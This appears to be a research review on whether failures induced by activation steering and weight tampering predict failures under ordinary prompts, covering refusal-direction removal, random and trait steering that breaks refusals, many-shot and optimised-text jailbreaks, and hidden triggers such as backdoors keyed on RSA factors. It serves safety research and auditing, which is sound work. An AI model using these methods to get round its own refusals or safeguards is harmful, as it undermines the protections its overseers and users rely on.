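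Casper and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this to work. The space of possible inputs is vast, but the model represents information in a more compressed and abstract form, closer to the concepts it uses. A failure that is hard to provoke through the input may therefore be easier to provoke by changing the internal states directly. They acknowledge that the steps from layer to layer are usually not surjective, so some internal states can't come from any real input. They regard allowing such states as a relaxation of the original problem, and this relaxation gives the method a chance of catching failures that developers haven't thought of.

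The approach works only if the adversary can find a switch that triggers the harmful behaviour. A model could spread the test for the factors over thousands of activations, or scramble it so thoroughly that no modest change imitates a match. The harmful behaviour could even be stored in encrypted form with the factors as the key, which would leave no switch to find. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such a model, but we can't assume that it doesn't when giving a worst-case guarantee.

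### What follows if the scope contains all text

The logical case for a wide scope is short. Let T be the set of text-reachable states and S any set that contains it:

> If every state in S leads to acceptable behaviour, and T is part of S, then every state in T leads to acceptable behaviour.

A developer who could establish the first condition would not need to list the prompts. A prompt containing the RSA factors produces a state in T whether or not anyone can write that prompt, so the guarantee covers that state. The guarantee also extends to the whole of a long answer, provided that one can judge acceptability step by step. After each new token, the text so far is something a person could have typed, so the next state is also in T.

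The implication holds in only one direction. If the model fails on a state that is in S but not in T, we can't infer whether any text input would make it fail. A similar failure might occur in a text-reachable state, but that has to be tested.

In practice, the condition most likely to fail is that S contains T. Developers generally work with perturbations of limited size around the states of prompts they have, so their S is a set of balls around those states. In the example with one number, the claim over balls of radius 0.5 is true, but the model still fails on the rare prompt at 3.1, which lies outside the balls.

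A larger radius would help, but a developer who doesn't know about the rare prompt can't tell how large to make it. The ball around 1.4 includes 3.1 only if the radius is at least 1.7. A ball that large also includes the unsafe range from 2.0 to 2.6, which no prompt produces. The developer has to repair that range too to make the claim true, and if the repair makes the model less useful, users get no extra protection from prompts to make up for it.

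Precautions against absurd states can widen the gap. When Casper and colleagues perturb activations, they keep the results between the smallest and largest unperturbed values in the current batch of examples, so that the attack is less likely to reach an irrelevant region. If the batch is the three known prompts, that range is 0.2 to 1.4, and the attack cannot reach the state at 3.1 at any radius. The limit is looser in a real model, where each activation has thousands of numbers and batches are much larger. But a rare trigger is by definition unlikely to be in the batch, and its state may fall outside the range the batch sets.

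The containment argument also applies in full only to a proof about S. A search of S that finds no failures gives some evidence for the same conclusion, and a more thorough search gives stronger evidence.

### Testing beyond the expected load

Engineers usually design a structure with a safety margin rather than prove that it will survive everything it could encounter. Che and colleagues give the example of buildings, which can withstand loads several times greater than intended. They propose testing language models for a similar margin by attacking their activations and weights as well as their inputs.

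Tampering tests have two purposes. One is to measure a danger that already exists for models whose weights anyone can download, customers can fine-tune, or thieves might leak. Nobody disputes that the tests are relevant to these models, but developers have sometimes left them out. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported adversarial testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. The other purpose is to learn about prompts that nobody has tried yet, which matters for every model, including those available only through a chat window. In Che and colleagues' experiments, tampering attacks took less computation than the best attacks on inputs.

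The comparison with buildings is persuasive up to a point. Load has a single scale, so a floor that holds five tonnes will also hold one, and a test at five tonnes covers ordinary use in the way that S is supposed to include T. Activations can vary in thousands of directions, and a model that withstands a large perturbation in one may fail under a small perturbation in another. A steered state also differs from the state a jailbreak produces in more than size. Builders set their safety margins with the help of long experience of how structures fail, and nobody has a comparable record for perturbed activations. Che and colleagues acknowledge that tampering and prompting may work through different mechanisms, but they rest their case partly on measured correlations between the two, so it doesn't depend on the analogy alone.

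*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors are better able to find problems when they have access to a model's internals, even if the public will only ever see its outputs. Many attacks on closed systems already depend on such access, because attackers develop them on a different model whose internals they can access and then try them on the closed one. Attacks on activations also take less computation than attacks on inputs, because the program improving the attack only has to trace the effect of each change from the output back to the layer under attack. Several studies of image classifiers had found that robustness to internal attacks was a good sign of robustness to attacks on inputs, though the paper describes this as an active area of research.

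*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on auditing by asking a system questions and reading its answers. It treats this as the minimum access for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors should have more. Stronger access brings its own risks, and the results of querying a system faithfully reflect how it behaves in practice. An auditor who overwrites activations gives up that faithfulness. A bad answer to a typed question is something the system did, but if nobody outside can steer the system, the auditor needs a further argument before counting a bad answer under steering against it.

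### Failures on states that mean nothing

The main objection to covering every state an adversary can induce is that a harmless model can fail in some of them for reasons unrelated to its character. Some of these failures are trivial. For example, an adversary that can add any vector just before the unembedding step can make a model output any token, however well-behaved the model is.

Other induced states have a meaning, but what they represent is false. For example, a model might control the doors of an office building and keep them locked at night unless there is good evidence of a fire. An adversary that imposes the "fire" state on a quiet evening gets every door unlocked. A guarantee over induced states would count this as a failure, even though unlocking the doors in a fire is a good rule. Training the model to ignore the imposed state might leave the doors locked in a real fire. Similarly,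 a model that defends a computer network has to predict what an intruder will do next, and an adversary might be able to make the model take the action it predicted.

Describing a situation handles the fire case better than imposing an internal state does. If the adversary describes a burning building, the overseer judges the model's behaviour in that situation, and unlocking the doors is correct. Changing the activations leaves the actual situation as it was. Casper and colleagues train the model's output to match the right answer for the original, unperturbed input, so unlocking the doors would count as an error. Imposing states instead of describing them made the method practical with existing tools, but it lost the distinction between a fire in the situation and one represented only in the activations.

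Christiano's notion of acceptability weakens the objection. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* explains that honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. The safety claim therefore still holds if a meaningless state makes the model produce gibberish. The objection applies only to states that lead to competent harm, and a random push seems more likely to produce nonsense than a working plan for a break-in. But an adversary's pushes aren't random, which limits how much this weakens the objection.

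Developers can also keep the adversary out of the last few layers, where it could dictate the output, and limit the size of its perturbations. However, Casper and colleagues report that perturbation size is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose the limit. Activations in the same layer can have very different normal ranges, so they also tried a distance measure that adjusts for this, but saw no clear difference in the results. A limit near the size of natural changes would have excluded the steering vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues, and one large enough to include them would presumably also allow many meaningless perturbations.

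Che and colleagues look for a single perturbation that works on any prompt, a restriction that seems more informative than a limit on size. A perturbation that works across many questions is more likely to have released an ability or tendency the model already had, whereas one made for a single question can force a particular answer out of the model.

Hubinger's weighting would give irrelevant states little weight, but it needs some adjustment before it can apply to activations. Given the proof by Mishra and colleagues, a steered state almost surely has a probability of zero in real use, so a literal weighting would ignore even the state that imitates a match for the RSA factors. The weight has to attach to what the state represents, such as "the model has found the factors", and someone has to identify that before they can say how likely it is.

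Another reply is to treat a failure under perturbation as a warning rather than a broken guarantee, which is close to how researchers use such failures. Casper and colleagues want models that hold up against jailbreaks, hidden triggers and other surprises that arrive through the input. They state that resistance to perturbations isn't their ultimate goal and that the threat they consider isn't an attacker with access to activations. Che and colleagues similarly use tampering to infer that a model may have failures that input tests would miss.

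After a warning, the developer still has to decide what to do. Suppose that overwriting one direction makes a coding model insert security flaws. The obvious next step is to search for prompts that move the model in that direction. If the search finds one, the developer has a failure that everyone would recognise. If it finds none, the state may be as harmless as the false fire alarm, or it may belong to a trigger that the search could not have found, such as the factors of RSA-2048. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the model's behaviour alone and would need the kind of understanding of its internals that Hubinger's proposal depended on.

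## Can a prompt reproduce a steered state?

A developer who has steered a model into a failure may want to know whether a prompt could produce the same internal state. Mishra and colleagues proved that, almost surely, no prompt reproduces it exactly. This does not by itself justify leaving steered states out of a guarantee for a model that people can only prompt, because any prompt that caused the same behaviour would serve an attacker just as well, whether its state was close to the steered one or quite different.

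### Recovering a prompt from its activations

The proof builds on the result of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely give different activations, a property called injectivity. Their argument treats the activation as a function of the model's weights. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the final activation at the last position when the weights are θ, and take the squared distance between the two activations:

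> h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts share a state only at weights where h is zero. Every step of a standard transformer's computation is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series, a kind of infinite polynomial. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Finding a single setting of the weights at which the two prompts give different states therefore rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand for every kind of pair. For instance, they switch off the rest of the network when the prompts differ in their last token, so the final state is just that token's embedding plus a marker for its position.

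Developers draw a model's starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, so the weights have zero probability of landing in the exceptional set, which has no volume. The proof shows that this probability stays zero during training by gradient descent, the standard procedure of nudging weights to reduce error. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

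For example, suppose a model has a single weight w. Prompt A gives the state w, and prompt B gives the state w². The two states are the same only if w is 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random between −2 and 2 will almost surely be neither.

The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the states are, so Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances, counting anything below 0.000001 as a collision. Among 100,000 prompts, the closest pair in an 8-billion-weight Llama model was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared the results. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion pairs per model.

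If no two prompts share a state, the state identifies the prompt. The same paper introduces an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. It can work one token at a time because each activation depends only on the current token and the tokens before it. Suppose the vocabulary is just "a", "b" and "c", and the hidden prompt is "ab". SipIt runs the model on each of the three letters and finds that only "a" reproduces the first recorded activation. It then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and only "ab" reproduces the second. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T × V tries, so a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes at most 2.56 million, compared with about 10¹⁰² for a search through whole prompts. SipIt also uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered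 every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a small, early language model, in an average of 28 seconds, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested recovery independently on the same model. At each position, their method searches among continuous vectors and then chooses a real token. At its most thorough setting, it recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, while the released version of SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison. Their method's errors fell mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded regions. These errors were easy to detect because the mismatch with the recorded activations jumped after a wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones. Activations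 that don't fit any prompt should therefore stand out, at least if one knows how long the prompt would have to be.

### Why steering misses every prompt

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between a steered state and a prompt's state. Their first theorem concerns a steering vector v drawn at random. In the model with one weight, steering prompt A gives w + v, which equals prompt B's state only if v = w² − w. This equation defines a curve in the (w, v) plane, and a random point almost surely does not lie on it. The same argument applies to each pair of prompts. Because there are finitely many pairs, the probability that the steered state matches any prompt's state is also zero.

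Researchers, however, usually compute steering vectors from the model's own activations on two contrasting sets of prompts rather than drawing them at random, so v is itself a function of the weights. The second theorem covers these difference-of-means vectors. For example, if v is w³ in the one-weight model, steering A gives w + w³, which equals w² only at w = 0.

The theorem requires at least two prompts in each contrasting set. If each set contained only one, B in one and A in the other, then v would be w² − w and steering A would give exactly B's state at every weight. The proof also assumes that the sets mix prompts of different lengths, and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that this is true of all practical sets, but chat models wrap every prompt in the same fixed tokens, so the last assumption seems to fail for them if those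 tokens count. This gap is probably harmless, because the proof needs only one weight setting at which the states differ, and in the simplest settings it uses, a final token that both sets share cancels out of the steering vector.

The third theorem is about an adversary who picks v to make a steered state match some prompt's state. This is easy at one position, where v can be the difference between the two activations. The theorem shows that if the adversary keeps adding the same v, the match almost surely breaks at the next position. Someone who could choose a new vector at every position could maintain the match indefinitely, but that amounts to copying one run's activations into another, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover removing a direction altogether, because that subtracts a different amount at each position, though it would be surprising if the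 answer were different in that case.

### Looking for the prompt anyway

Experiments can't confirm a proof that no prompt reproduces a steered state, but Mishra and colleagues examined how the search for such a prompt fails. They used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered each model in two ways, by subtracting the refusal direction and by using an "evil" persona vector, which makes a model answer like a malicious character. They tested ten prompts with each vector.

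SipIt recovered the prompts from the unsteered activations, but with the steered ones it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. This is roughly what one would expect, since the first position has only as many possible activations as the vocabulary has tokens, and the steering vector has moved the activation away from all of them. SipIt also assumes that the prompt is as long as the original, so the failure doesn't by itself rule out longer prompts.

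To get a prompt anyway, they then chose, at each position, the token whose activation was nearest to the steered one. This usually reproduced the original prompt word for word, and otherwise came close. The request for a program to hack into a secure network came back intact apart from a special token at the end. Without steering, the models always responded to the reconstructed prompts as they normally would, including by refusing. Stronger steering didn't make other tokens any nearer.

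Geometry explains this for small pushes. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers a prompt from noisy activations if the noise at each position is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidates, because the true token then remains the nearest. Steering vectors can be much longer than that. Recovery may still work with the longer ones because they point in a direction unrelated to the differences between tokens. A push at right angles to all those differences adds the same amount to every squared distance, so it doesn't change the ranking of candidates, however large it is.

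In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. A model that has seen many such examples will often comply with the next request too. They placed up to 64 examples before a test request, using answers they had obtained by steering, and measured how far the unsteered activations on the request and its answer were from the steered activations on the same words. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the attack success rate rose with 32 or 64 examples. They conclude that the examples and the steering vector get past refusal by different internal means. In the other two models, the success rate followed different patterns and the distance rose only slightly, but it never came near zero.

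This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Dozens of examples change a model's activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, such as topic and format, so the total distance might grow even if the part that controls refusal moved closer to its steered value. The success rate is also inflated, because it counts any answer that avoids a list of stock refusal phrases. With 64 examples, the Llama model responded to the hacking request with a social media programme to promote a secure network, which would not help a hacker.

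A few smaller attempts also failed. An automatic prompt optimiser produced an instruction to comply without warnings, and the model refused it. When told to, the Llama model copied out a steered answer word for word, but its activations on those words still didn't match the steered ones. This last result is the most informative because the text was identical and only the internal process that produced it differed.

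### What exact equality leaves open

The theorem applies to a steering vector of any length except zero. In the earlier example with one number, an ordinary prompt puts the state at 0.9. If someone adds a millionth to that, no prompt produces the resulting state, yet the model behaves just as it did before. Nearly every vector is unreachable in this sense, including those that differ from a prompt's state by an amount no experiment could detect. So unreachability can't distinguish a dangerous steered state from a harmless one.

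The theorem isn't strictly true of such small pushes on a real computer, because computers round numbers. A common 16-bit format stores numbers near 0.9 in steps of about 0.004, so adding a millionth changes nothing, and the original prompt reproduces the "steered" state exactly. Useful steering vectors are far too large to be rounded away, but rounding still takes the model outside the theorem's assumptions, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge.

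Rounding can also break injectivity. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ different values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10²⁰⁴²⁹ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a final activation. This argument doesn't work if the state includes the activations at every position, because the number of possible states then grows much faster than the number of prompts. Nobody has found such a pair, and tests suggest that collisions are extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models whose weights they had rounded to 8 or 4 bits, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in Llama 3 and Qwen models after rounding the activations themselves to 8 bits. Those tests compared prompts with one another. Mishra and colleagues tested steered states by repeating their experiments on a Llama model rounded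 to 4 bits, and got similar results.

The more serious gap concerns states that are close to the steered state but not equal to it, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Their results suggest that ordinary distance from the steered state is a poor guide to which prompts are harmful. The nearest prompt was usually the original one, which is harmless because the model refuses it. The prompts with 64 examples were further away, but the model refused them less.

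*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes the space of activations as divided into basins. If an activation is disturbed a little, later layers tend to pull it back towards the natural states in its basin, and on this hypothesis steering works by moving the activation into another basin. Two states could then be close together on either side of a boundary and behave differently, or far apart in the same basin and behave alike. *Activation Flow* (2026) notes that different steering vectors at the same layer can produce the same change in behaviour to first order, meaning for small pushes. If steering can produce a behaviour through many different states, there is little reason to require a prompt to go through one in particular.

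### Steering that imitates a prompt

The reverse question is much easier to answer, since some set of activation edits can always imitate a given prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that adding a steering prompt changes the activations on the answer's tokens, and that these changes can be written as an intervention on the activations the model would have had without it. The exact changes are complicated because they depend on the steering prompt, the original prompt and the answer so far, so the paper looks for simpler functions that approximate them.

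Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out when a single steering vector can do this for one attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention step. A head takes a weighted average over the tokens it can see. Each token's key determines its weight, and its value is what it contributes:

> output = (sum of weight × value) ÷ (sum of weights)

Suppose the last token of a request has weight 3 and value 10, and the other tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 6. Appending a prompt token with weight 1 and value 2 makes the output (24 + 30 + 2) ÷ 8 = 7. Steering can get the same output without the extra token by giving the last token the combined weight of the two tokens, 4, and their weighted average value, 8, because (24 + 32) ÷ 8 is also 7. This is possible as long as some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value, so that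 the steering vector can set the two separately.

The match holds at one layer, for the activation the head is computing from, with the other activations fixed. The same vector also gives an exact match for a family of other activations. Outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts, or steering at more positions, generally shrink the family. Zhu and Zhu measured attention outputs on 100 examples in a 7-billion-weight model, and the errors grew with distance and with the number of tokens, much as expected from the theory. They don't claim that the match holds for the whole model.

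This is consistent with Mishra and colleagues. In the one-number example, an attacker can imitate the rare prompt exactly by adding 2.9 to move the state from 0.2 to 3.1. An attacker who can steer freely can imitate any prompt this way, even though most steering has no prompt that matches it exactly.

Zhu and Zhu's second finding may matter more for reachability. Across four models and five tasks, steering only the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens, often had much of the same effect as steering throughout the answer. Once the brief steering ends, the model runs normally on text it has written itself. Zhu and Zhu don't yet know whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the words they led the model to write. If it persists through the words, a text containing the same words would produce much the same continuation without steering.

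Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare prompts and steering by their effect on behaviour. In their account a model has a degree of belief that it should be playing a certain character. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the character, while steering changes how plausible it was to begin with, and both add to the same total:

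> log-odds of answering in character = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other four letters are constants that the researchers fit to the model's answers. Log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%. Suppose b is −6, a is 2, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches 50% after 36 examples, since the square root of 36 is 6. With steering of strength 1, the log-odds start at −4, so 16 examples are enough. On this account, we can calculate how many examples a given amount of steering replaces.

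The main tests of the formula used a Llama model with 8 billion weights. After up to 128 examples, the model answered yes or no when asked whether it would say statements that fit characters such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. The formula no longer holds when steering is very strong, and in some models the steering vectors had no clear effect.

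Mishra and colleagues object that the two methods can't be equivalent, since steering takes the model to states that no set of examples reproduces. They are right about the mechanism, but this doesn't refute the formula. The formula predicts the probability of an answer, and many internal states can give the same probability. An attacker who wants a forbidden answer cares about that probability. But a yes or no about a character's opinions is much simpler than a working set of instructions, and a formula that predicts one may not predict the other.

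### Text that imitates steering

Researchers have also tried to answer the question directly by searching for text that brings a model's activations as close as possible to steered ones. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) did this with a vector that makes a model answer English questions in German. The target was the activations that the vector produces at four layers, on the fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's reply. A program adjusted 20 tokens at the end of the prompt to bring the unsteered activations closer to that target.

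The distance fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero, which is consistent with the theorem. The texts still reproduced the behaviour almost completely. With a separate text for each of 30 questions, the four models answered in German between 87% and 100% of the time. In the model with the lowest score, adding the vector itself at the same positions gave 90%. Akar also averaged the changes in activation that the optimised texts caused and used the result as a steering vector. At double strength, this vector produced German answers 80% of the time.

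German is an easy case, because anyone can get a German answer by asking for one. The experiment therefore shows only that a search guided by activations can find text that produces German answers. The steering was also gentler than in the experiments by Mishra and colleagues, who added their vectors at every position and throughout the answer.

Akar's results give another reason to distrust plain distance. One variant searched for a single text that would work for many questions, and halfway through the search a larger model rewrote the text into readable language. With the smallest Gemma model, the rewriting raised the share of German answers on new questions from 73% to 97%, though the final distance to the target was about the same. When Akar let the search use 20 arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens, it got closer to the target than any text did, but replacing each vector with the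 nearest real token produced no German answers.

The match was only partial for refusal. The optimised text usually stopped the models from using refusal phrases, but it got them to produce harmful content much less often. This was partly because the steering that Akar imitated didn't reliably produce harmful content either. Akar concludes that closeness to the steered activations is a useful proxy for behaviour but doesn't guarantee it.

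Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, found much the same with a narrower target. They optimised text to suppress only the activations' component along the refusal direction, leaving the rest of the state free. The best text prevented refusal phrases nearly as well as removing the direction inside the model did. But stricter classifiers, which look for harmful content, found very little with the text and a good deal with direct removal. In a separate test on one family of models, optimised text also worked less well on the larger models, though computing power was limited and a longer search might have done better.

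These results support a difference between prompting and steering for refusal, and they are better evidence for it than the theorem. Text can push a model along the refusal direction, but in these experiments doing so didn't produce most of the harmful behaviour. However, the searches were short, the models were small or old, and failing to find a prompt that produces the behaviour is only weak evidence that none exists.

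### A measure of closeness

A safety guarantee depends on whether any text-reachable state lies in the same failure region as the steered state. Suppose the nearest text-reachable state is a distance d from the steered state, and every state within a distance ρ of the steered state leads to the same failure. If d is less than ρ, some prompt triggers the failure. In the one-number example, steering puts the state at 2.4 and the unsafe range ends at 2.6, so ρ is 0.2. The nearest prompt is at 3.1, so d is 0.7, and the steered failure is no evidence that a prompt would cause the same failure. In thousands of dimensions, a prompt may still reach the failure when d is greater than ρ, because the region can extend much further in some directions than in others.

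The theorem proves only that d is greater than zero. A search can put an upper limit on d by finding a prompt at that distance, but a developer who has the prompt can run it and read the answer without using d. Distance would be most useful for showing that no prompt reaches the region of failure. This requires a lower limit on d over all prompts and the full extent of the region, and nobody knows how to get either for a large model.

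A more practical measure compares answers instead of activations. Let x be a request and t a piece of text that someone adds to it. For answers y drawn from the steered model, the gap is the average of

> log [P_steered(y | x) ÷ P(y | x + t)]

where the second probability comes from the unsteered model. The gap is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. At about 0.7, a typical steered answer is half as likely from the prompted model as from the steered one. Because this measure ignores the route through the network, it treats a prompt as close whenever it has the same effect.

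The test needs safeguards. A text that contains the steered answer and an instruction to repeat it would score well, but the score would be meaningless, as the copying experiment by Mishra and colleagues illustrates. The same added text should therefore have to work on many requests that weren't used in the search. Differences in wording also widen the gap between answers that are equally harmful, so a strict judge should compare how often each model gives harmful content. Even two steering vectors computed from different samples of prompts won't give identical answers, and the difference between their answers would be a sensible standard for "close enough".

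If added text met that standard for failures found by steering, the proof that exact matches don't exist would hardly matter in deciding what a guarantee should cover. If the gap stayed wide as the search grew longer and better, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that steering can produce behaviour that prompts can't. None of these experiments measured the gap this way, and not all of the searches had levelled off. When Akar doubled the number of search steps for refusal, the optimised text elicited harmful content more often from both models tested.

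## Do failures under steering and tampering predict failures under prompts?

A failure under steering could be evidence about how a model responds to prompts, even if no prompt produces the steered state. If models that fail easily under steering also tend to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, a developer could use steering, which takes little compute, to estimate how well a model will resist jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. That prediction relies on a comparison between models. A stronger prediction is that if a particular model fails under steering, some prompt will make it fail too. Nearly all the data are about the comparison between models, and a correlation there wouldn't establish the stronger prediction for any particular model.

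### How easily steering removes refusals

In the best-known result, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing the refusal direction makes chat models comply with harmful requests and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to find this direction in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They computed one candidate direction per layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested the candidates from all but the last fifth of the layers on further prompts. Of the candidates whose removal barely changed the model's answers to harmless prompts, they kept the one whose removal left the fewest refusals.

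The refusal direction was chosen by a search, so it shows how little an attacker with access to activations needs to change, but not whether refusals are fragile in general. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested general fragility by steering models in random directions. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. For each model, the researchers drew 1,000 random vectors, half to three quarters as long as an average activation, and added each one at a middle layer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in 4.6% of the combinations of vector and request, and Qwen 2.5 7B in 3.8%. Llama's rate was 13% for requests about fraud but only 0.1% for requests about sexual content.

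These were mostly real failures, since the judge counted gibberish as safe and Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than 1% at this strength. Pushing against the refusal direction doesn't explain them, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that steering in the early and middle layers disturbs the computation that leads to a refusal before it is complete.

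They also steered Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits activations into many components, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The average failure rate was again 4.6%. Of 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one refusal, including features for harmless concepts such as "brand identity". That count is less alarming than it may seem, because a feature with an independent 4.6% chance on each of 100 requests would break at least one refusal 99% of the time. It is more informative that the failures didn't carry over well between requests. The most effective feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that broke refusals in one category was usually not much more likely than others to break those in another. If a failure under one vector is a poor guide to the same vector's effect on the next request, it is unlikely to be a good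 guide to whether a jailbreak will work.

Averaging successful random vectors can make steering much more effective. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on a request for bomb-making instructions, then tested the result on the other 99 requests. Averaging 20 vectors shrinks whatever they don't share by a factor of about 4.5 and leaves the shared part unchanged. For Falcon3 7B, the success rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, which suggests that the successful vectors had a common component. The rate fell for one of the larger Qwen models, so averaging doesn't always help.

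Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, also added random noise to activations. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 18% of their requests without noise and 42% with noise at its most vulnerable layer. The figure rises to 92% if a request counts as broken when noise at any layer works, but that gives the attacker about 32 tries. They rescaled the noise to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it disturbed, which made it exactly as long as the activation, though they describe the shifts as minor. A prompt would seldom cause a comparable shift by accident.

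### Why a vector for something else can weaken refusals

In practice, people use steering vectors that are neither random nor aimed at refusal. Li and colleagues computed vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Qwen 14B normally gave unsafe answers to 4% of the JailbreakBench requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%. The attacks were short templates that told the model either to begin with a given sentence or not to apologise.

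The 42% is an extreme case. Steering without an attack usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points, and some vectors lowered it. For example, steering towards cooperation with other AI systems generally made the models harder to jailbreak, so a vector's effect on safety is hard to predict from the name of its trait.

The angle between a steering vector and the refusal direction is a much better guide to the vector's effect on attack success. Li and colleagues measured each vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. They compared this with how fast the attack success rate rose as they increased the steering strength. With the template that dictates the opening sentence, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models and about zero in the smallest.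 In Qwen 14B, a vector with 0.1 lower similarity raised the success rate by about 18 points more per unit of strength. Each correlation rests on only nine vectors, but the pattern held for nearly every model and attack.

Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their harmful features had almost no similarity to the refusal direction. The two results are compatible if refusals can break in more than one way. A vector for a trait may weaken refusals by pointing partly against the refusal direction, while a large push in an unrelated direction may disrupt the model's computation. Li and colleagues' test also allows for other causes, because removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction typically shrank the vector's effect on safety by only 15% to 25%.

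Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, did better by learning which direction to remove. If v is the steering vector and r a learned direction of length 1, they use

> v* = v − ⟨r, v⟩r

which is v without its component along r. They trained r so that the model would refuse harmful requests at least as often as it does without steering, while keeping the intended effect of v and not refusing more harmless requests. On Qwen 14B, averaged over three traits and seven kinds of test, steering had raised the attack success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the ordinary refusal direction brought it down to 18.8%, and removing the learned direction brought it to 7.5%, slightly below the rate without steering. The corrected vectors kept about 88% of the intended effect. They also held up against three methods of automated jailbreaking that Li and Kasneci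 had not used in training.

If a model misbehaves under a self-awareness vector, but removing one component stops the misbehaviour and leaves the trait largely intact, then the trait wasn't the cause. A prompt that brings out the trait, such as a question about the model's own nature, need not have the same side effect. The failure does suggest that anything that moves the model along the learned direction could be dangerous, so it would be more useful to search for prompts that do this than to conclude that talking to the model about its nature is dangerous.

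### When the developer does the steering

In these experiments, the person steering can be an attacker, a tester or the developer. In the last case, the steered states are what users get. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied developers who steer a model for harmless reasons while the attacker can only send prompts. One of their vectors made models more willing to answer, and they computed it entirely from harmless instructions. The other made models write in JSON, a format that other programs can read. For the JSON vector they first found the average position z, along a direction u, of prompts that ask for JSON, and then moved every activation to that position:

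> h ← h + (z − ⟨h, u⟩)u

Both vectors worked as intended. For instance, the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. But they also weakened refusals. On 400 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated method that combines several persuasion techniques succeeded against Llama 2 7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Two other methods also succeeded more often with steering, but Xiong and colleagues tested them on only 50 requests, so one method's rise from 10% to 20% amounts to five more successes.

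The steering changed the models' predictions most in the first few words of the answer. A model that begins with "I can't" will usually go on to refuse, and one that begins with an opening JSON bracket has already started to answer. Steering only needs to change those first words, because the model tends to continue what it has begun. A prompt can change them too, which is a plausible reason why steering and jailbreaks reinforce each other here.

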